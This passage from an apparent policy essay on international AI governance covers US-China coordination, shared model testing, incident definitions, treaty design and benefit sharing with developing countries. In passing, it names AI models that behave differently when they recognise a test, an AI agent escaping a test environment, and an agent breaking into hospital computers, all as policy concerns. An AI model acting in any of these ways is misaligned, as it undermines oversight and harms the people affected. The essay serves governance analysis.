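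This is the American account, and Chinese officials could make a similar complaint. Trump's June order divides the work on frontier models among the Treasury, the NSA, the Department of Homeland Security, the Commerce Department and several White House offices. Washington also has trouble making commitments that outlast an election, whereas Beijing has trouble sending someone with the authority to make them. A Chinese delegate who had studied Biden's order before going to Geneva would have seen it revoked less than a year later.

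China could solve part of its problem by setting up a Communist Party "leading group" on AI, a committee with authority over several agencies. Wang Yiwei of Renmin University thinks it may be ready to do so. Before Xi Jinping's visit in September 2026, American officials had hoped for a joint working group of technical experts with authority to negotiate. Instead, the two governments included AI in their trade talks.

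### Agreeing on tests instead of laws

Governments can share a method for testing models and still keep their own laws. For example, they could agree on how to measure a model's ability to break into a network, and each would decide what to do about the result. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace suggests technical exchanges on how to assess the risk of losing control of AI, and on models that behave differently when they recognise a test. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) reports that Sheehan thinks such exchanges could improve safety without binding either side to limits. AI safety institutes from friendly countries have already run joint tests. Washington's main difficulty is that its hacking benchmark is classified, so it would have to develop a separate test that it could show to others.

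Regulators could go further through mutual recognition, in which each accepts reports from the other's laboratories as it would from its own. Some governments already do this for telecommunications equipment. For AI, it would save companies from repeating the same tests in each market, but it works only if both regulators require such reports. The EU's Code of Practice expects most developers who sign it to use outside evaluators, and Illinois requires them. California does not, so it has no requirement that a foreign report could satisfy. A more promising partner for the EU's AI Office is the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which has agreements to test models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release.

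Technical standards bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) offer another route. Siddiqui and colleagues recommend that American and Chinese experts use these bodies to discuss reliability and adversarial testing, and limit the discussion to the safety of commercial products. The politics are fairly favourable. Xi called for shared technical standards in July 2026, as EconoTimes notes, and both Trump and Biden wanted Americans to take part in setting international standards. James Andrew Lewis, who has negotiated with China, thinks standards and guidelines are more realistic than arms control. But if experts leave out everything related to national security, their standards won't cover the dangers that worry governments most.

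Agreeing on what counts as an incident may be the most urgent remedy, because the United States and China have already promised to warn each other. Even friendly governments define incidents differently. Suppose an AI agent breaks into a hospital's computers and locks its records, but nobody is hurt. The EU's code would give the developer five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, or two if the attack seriously disrupted critical infrastructure. California usually allows 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger. But the American laws define a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, so a developer there might conclude it didn't have to report the break-in.

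Beijing might also want to count a false political story that spreads widely as an incident, while Washington would probably regard it as a matter of free speech. The two governments could leave that argument unsettled and begin with a short list of events that alarm them both, such as an AI agent escaping from a test environment. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggests an even easier start, which is to discuss incidents that are already public.

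### One model, three regulators

Suppose a Chinese company wants to offer the same chatbot in California, the EU and China. It used 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train the model and earns $1 billion a year, so the strictest rules in California and the EU apply. One laboratory that all three regulators trust tests the chatbot on 1,000 tasks. The numbers are invented, and the table simplifies what each regulator cares about.

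| Subject | Tasks | Relevant in California | Relevant in the EU | Relevant in China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | 200 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Chemical and biological weapons | 200 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Escaping human control | 100 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Discrimination | 100 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Large-scale manipulation | 100 | No | Yes | No |
| Political and other banned content | 300 | No | No | Yes |
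| **Total** | **1,000** | **500** | **700** | **800** |

If the company tested separately for each regulator, it would run 2,000 tasks. Sharing the results would cut that to 1,000. All three regulators would use the 400 tasks on hacking and weapons.

Regulators could reach different decisions from the same test results without any change to their laws. Suppose the model succeeds at 60 of the 200 hacking tasks. California sets no pass mark, so the company would publish its assessment and explain how it handles the risk. The EU's AI Office could ask whether the safeguards are good enough, and fine the company if it broke the law. China's CAC might care less about the model's skill than about whether it writes malware for anyone who asks.

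Political content is harder. Suppose the model refuses to answer 285 of the 300 questions on banned subjects. The CAC would probably approve, but European officials might see some of the same refusals as a threat to the right to information. The company would then need two versions. If it used a separate filter to block the answers in China, the laboratory could still use the other 700 results. If it retrained the model for China instead, other behaviour might change, so the laboratory would have to test both versions. That would take 1,500 tasks and reduce the saving from half to a quarter.

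The regulators would also have to trust results they couldn't fully check, because the laboratory could not safely give all three governments its tasks on biological weapons. The laboratory could let each government pick 20 tasks at random and watch the tests. Markers would still need a common marking guide, since in joint tests even institutes from friendly countries disagreed about what counted as harm.

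### How to tell whether governance is the obstacle

The United States and the EU have different rules but trust each other more than either trusts China. If American and European testers began to accept each other's results, different laws alone could not explain why the United States and China fail to do the same, and mistrust would be a more likely reason. If American and European testers also failed, differences in governance would look like a more serious obstacle. Disputes over how the EU treats American companies could also be the cause, so the reasons each side gave would help to identify it.

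American and Chinese officials could try a more direct test at their next meeting. Each side would receive the same 20 descriptions of AI incidents, with the names of countries and companies removed, and separately mark the ones that call for a warning within a day. If their lists differed widely, they would know which definitions to work on first. If the lists were nearly the same and the two sides still could not agree on rules for the channel, the obstacle would be something other than their definitions. The test would also show whether the delegates in the room could answer without consulting their governments.

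## What would bring countries without frontier AI into an agreement?

Even if the United States and China agreed on common tests and limits, they would still need help from other countries. Most of those countries could not train a frontier model, but they could refuse to host secret data centres, stop chip smuggling, report incidents and enforce rules on how people use existing models. That work takes money and staff, and a government with more urgent problems will want something in return.

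Supporters of universal bodies want countries without frontier AI included from the start, but those who favor small groups worry that a treaty broad enough for every country to join will require almost nothing of its members.

### Does a larger membership weaken a treaty?

The political scientists Downs, Rocke and Barsoom argued in 1998 that agreements tend to become deeper if they start with few members. Gilligan replied in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?* (2004) that this trade-off between breadth and depth arises only when every member has to adopt the same policy.

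Gilligan illustrates the argument with eleven states that disagree about pollution. The cleanest would produce 1 unit, the next 2, and so on up to 11. The agreement's members vote on a common ceiling, which is set at the level the middle member prefers.

| Agreement | Ceiling | Total pollution |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 66 |
| The five cleanest states | 3 | 63 |
| All eleven states | 6 | 51 |
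| All eleven, each cutting its own pollution by a quarter | Different for each | 49.5 |

The small group, under the stricter ceiling, removes only 3 units of pollution because the six dirtiest states stay outside. The looser ceiling removes 15 units if everyone signs, but the dirtiest state might refuse because it would have to cut 5. If each state instead cuts its pollution by a quarter, the dirtiest state cuts only 2.75 units, and total pollution falls slightly more than under the looser ceiling.

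In *Is there a “Depth versus Participation” dilemma in international cooperation?*, Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues (2013) tested the trade-off by comparing the terms of 211 global environmental agreements with the number of countries that had ratified each one by 2006.

| Feature of the agreement | Estimated effect on ratifications |
|---|---|
| Specific numerical targets | 30% fewer |
| Monitoring or enforcement | No significant effect |
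| A procedure for settling disputes | 29% more |
| Help for all members | 79% more |
| Help for developing countries | 648% more |

On these estimates, an agreement with both specific targets and help for developing countries would attract about five times as many ratifications as one with neither. Governments could therefore set specific targets and still gain members, if they also paid for help to developing countries.

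The last figure is probably too high to be the effect of aid alone, because governments tend to include aid in treaties they want the whole world to join, such as those on climate and desertification. Bernauer and colleagues also acknowledge that many enforcement clauses may exist only on paper, which would explain why they deter nobody. The study counts ratifications, so it can't show whether countries kept their promises.

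*A dynamic analysis of international environmental agreements under partial cooperation* models climate agreements and finds that broad, shallow and short-lived ones leave countries better off than narrow, deep and long-lived ones. That result may not carry over to AI. Greenhouse gases do their damage gradually, so modest cuts by many countries help, but a modest limit on AI might not help at all if one developer can still build a system that nobody can control.

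A ban on the most dangerous training therefore has to be the same everywhere, and Gilligan expects a trade-off when all countries must accept the same terms. But most countries would give up little by accepting the ban, and their other duties could differ. For example, the United States and China could accept inspectors, while Ghana reported incidents and checked chip imports. Adding Ghana would then not have to weaken the limits on the two leading powers.

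### Nuclear technology in return for renouncing the bomb

The Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970 and now has 191 parties. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them, and the nuclear powers promised to pursue disarmament. The treaty also recognises every party's right to civilian nuclear technology. The Non-Aligned Movement, a group made up mainly of developing countries, calls this right an integral part of the treaty's "grand bargain" in its *Statement by The Delegation of the Republic of Indonesia* (2026).

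Much of the civilian help comes through the IAEA, the agency that inspects nuclear sites. Its head, Rafael Grossi, reported in *IAEA Director General's Introductory Statement to the Board of Governors* that the agency's cooperation programme had €135.4 million for 2024 and supported 151 countries and territories, an average of about €900,000 each. The programme supported 1,783 fellowships and scientific visits, and more than 3,700 people attended its training courses. The agency has also supplied radiotherapy machines to Kenya, Malawi and Niger. Nuclear power is much less widespread, with reactors operating in only 31 countries.

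Many members of the IAEA don't pay for this help. According to the agency, 111 of its 177 members paid their full share of the main cooperation fund in 2024, 16 paid part of it and 50 paid nothing. Payments reached 99.6% of the target in 2025, but the G-77 and China (2026), a bloc of developing countries, complained to the agency's board that the programme's total new resources had fallen. The EU (2026) told the same meeting that its member states and the European Commission had contributed more than €26 million in 2025.

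Developing countries also complain about how nuclear technology is shared. The Non-Aligned Movement says that export controls unduly restrict civilian technology, and that some nuclear powers have helped countries outside the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The G-77 and China object to making nuclear security a condition of receiving help.

The nuclear powers' promise to disarm causes even more resentment. In May 2026 the parties' five-yearly review ended without an agreed text for the third consecutive time. Disagreement over Iran blocked the final draft, which had lost much of its stronger language on disarmament, according to the UN's *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). The conference president, Do Hung Viet, called a third failure "disastrous for this regime" (Arms Control Today, *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, 2026).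 The treaty's legal obligations remain in force.

A payment of €900,000 a year probably would not persuade any government to give up nuclear weapons. Many of the countries that gave them up probably cared more about their neighbours making the same promise. Countries without frontier AI may have less reason to value each other's promises, because few of them could build a dangerous model. They would mainly want promises from the United States and China, and the nuclear record suggests that they would resent a limit that the leading countries did not keep themselves.

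The comparison with nuclear technology also fails because suppliers of AI would find it harder to share the benefits while withholding the dangerous uses. A radiotherapy machine can't destroy a city, but a model that helps a student write software may also help a criminal hack a bank.

### Payments and trade limits to protect the ozone layer

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, including the CFCs once common in refrigerators and spray cans. It gives developing countries more time, and a fund set up in 1990 helps them switch. It also bars members from trading the controlled chemicals with non-members.

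When the Montreal Protocol took effect in 1989, its members were 29 states and the European Community, which together accounted for 82% of the world's CFC consumption, according to Gilligan. Every UN member has since joined. Members have phased out nearly all the chemicals the protocol first covered, and the ozone layer is slowly recovering.

China joined the Montreal Protocol in 1991 and India in 1992, soon after members agreed to create a fund for developing countries. The trade limits were already in the 1987 text, so the timing suggests the money made a difference. The limits may have mattered too, because they were about to take effect.

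Members added hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which warm the climate, in 2016. World production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024, and almost all parties have met their first targets, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026). The fund has approved $174.5 million for the first stage of 91 countries' plans, or about $1.9 million per country.

Donors now give less than experts advise. An expert panel estimated that developing countries would need between $1.230 billion and $1.692 billion for 2027 to 2029 (allAfrica, *Rwanda*, 2026). In November 2026 members approved $695 million (EcoPortal, *Las Partes aprobaron una reposición de 695 millones de dólares*, 2026), which is 41% to 57% of the estimate.

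The Montreal Protocol is in one respect a better model for AI than the nuclear treaty, because trade limits could give countries a reason to join. Bogaart and colleagues estimate that the United States and China have about 82% of the computing power from recent AI chips. The protocol's first members happened to account for the same share of CFC consumption. If the United States and China both joined an AI agreement and stopped selling chips to outsiders, countries would find it harder to get chips without joining. But if only one of them joined, outsiders could buy from the other. Trade limits would not stop people from downloading open models either.

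The larger difference is that companies found substitutes for CFCs, so the Montreal Protocol's fund could calculate what it would cost a factory to switch and pay roughly that amount. Frontier AI has no safe substitute, and nobody can calculate what a country would lose by giving up a technology that doesn't exist yet.

### What the leading powers could share

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) examines ways to give more countries access to AI's economic and social benefits. Scholefield and colleagues suggest including benefit sharing in a treaty to attract states far from the frontier. The table lists four kinds of benefit and the conditions an agreement might attach to them.

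| Benefit | Who could pay | What recipients could accept in return | Could it spread dangerous abilities? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to models | Developers, through lower prices; governments, through subsidies or export loans | Safety standards and limits on passing access on | Yes, if recipients get the weights; less if the developer runs the model |
| Compute | Governments, charities or cloud companies | Chip registration and limits on training | Yes for large clusters; little for small cloud accounts |
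| Income | AI companies, or taxpayers in the leading countries | The agreement's rules, with payments suspended after a breach | Indirectly, because money can buy chips |
| Training of evaluators | AI safety institutes, universities or charities | Incident reports and shared test results | Little for general methods; more for tests on hacking and weapons |

Access to frontier models could encourage countries without them to join an agreement. In January 2025 a ChatGPT Plus subscription cost $240 a year everywhere, at least a fifth of average income in the poorest countries. Developers could charge less there, although customers elsewhere might disguise their location to get the lower price. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that a US-led group train a model together and offer access through a central service. Licensed organisations in each member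 country could then adapt the model for local use.

A central service could watch for misuse and cut off a customer, which makes sharing safer for everyone else but leaves the recipient dependent on the supplier. The offer is also worth less because the best open model is free and only about three months behind, so members would mainly gain a short head start.

An agreement could offer these countries compute, through either a shared computing centre or cloud accounts paid for by donors. Cloud accounts are safer because the provider can limit or end them, whereas chips delivered to a country usually stay there. Modest amounts of compute would not be enough to build a frontier model. Compute cost an estimated $78 million for GPT-4, released in 2023, and $191 million for Google's Gemini Ultra.

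Computing power is also of little use without skilled staff, electricity and internet access. Only 37% of people in sub-Saharan Africa were online in 2023. Because of such obstacles, *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) questions whether spreading access to AI would help poor communities more than other development projects. A government might reasonably prefer help expanding its electricity grid to a share in a supercomputer.

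**Income.** Money would let governments make that choice. Companies could give away part of their profits directly, or a public body could collect and distribute the money. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) proposes AI development funds run through the UN, the World Bank and regional development banks. A 1% levy on $100 billion of AI sales would raise $1 billion a year, more than four times the average annual amount of the new ozone funding. Companies and their shareholders would probably resist.

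Sharing income could also reduce the pressure to race, as it does in Tan's model. Dennis and colleagues warn that sharing the technology itself could increase it. A state that is far behind might stay out of the race, but enter if donated technology gave it a chance of winning.

**Training evaluators** is the most direct help with safety and probably the cheapest. Trained officials could test models in local languages and recognise incidents early, but they may leave for better-paid jobs abroad. In 2022, reportedly only one in five AI researchers trained in India stayed there. Donors would therefore have to help pay for posts as well as courses, and keep the most sensitive test methods out of the syllabus.

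All four offers come with conditions that recipients may dislike. The bloc of developing countries that rejects security conditions on nuclear help could well reject safety conditions on AI help. Dennis and colleagues point out that a donor could also use the benefits for coercion, or withdraw them after a country had come to rely on them. Donors could ease that concern by paying several years of contributions in advance into a fund they do not control alone.

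Countries without frontier AI may still accept an agreement because they are worried too. Rein Tammsaar, the Estonian ambassador who co-chaired the UN's Global Dialogue, said developing countries fear falling so far behind that they "may not be able to recover" (Global Issues' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’* (2026)).

### How much donors have promised

The sums Dennis and colleagues list are small compared with the cost of frontier AI. In 2023 the UK, Canada, the United States, the Gates Foundation and African partners committed £80 million (about $100 million) to AI for development in Africa. In 2024 the United States announced a partnership with $100 million for skills and access in developing countries. Between January 2020 and September 2023, the US export bank approved nearly $8 million in finance for foreign purchases of American AI. Microsoft and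 the Emirati company G42 have a larger, $1 billion project in Kenya, but it covers digital services in general.

China has promised infrastructure and access to AI products through its Global AI Governance Initiative, and WAICO plans to offer training. Neither Dennis and colleagues nor Xinhua gives an amount for either promise. Dennis and colleagues' list ends in 2024, so it does not cover payments by the UN, China, the United States or companies in 2025 and 2026. A public register of payments and their conditions would show whether donors were buying safety work, markets or diplomatic support.

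### Testing whether benefits buy commitments

Before anyone negotiates a treaty, donors could test whether offering benefits persuades countries to make commitments. Suppose 20 countries without frontier AI wanted help, and donors had money for ten. Donors could choose ten by lot and offer them trained evaluators and cloud accounts in return for passing a law that requires companies to report AI incidents. The other ten would be invited to adopt the same model law, with help to follow two years later.

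If seven of the first ten passed the law and only two of the others did, the offer probably caused the difference. If the offer had no effect, the first group would lead by at least that much only about 3.5% of the time. Donors would then need to check whether companies had filed reports, because a government might pass the law for the money and never enforce it.

A separate test is needed to show whether including more countries weakens commitments. The nine governments that signed the Paris Declaration on AI safety in November 2026 could draft a binding version, with strict duties for countries that host frontier developers and lighter ones for the rest, and publish it before inviting others to negotiate. If 50 more countries joined and the strict duties survived, supporters of universal bodies would have good evidence that broad membership need not weaken commitments. If the newcomers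 removed the strict duties, even though those duties did not apply to them, the case for starting with a small group would be much stronger.
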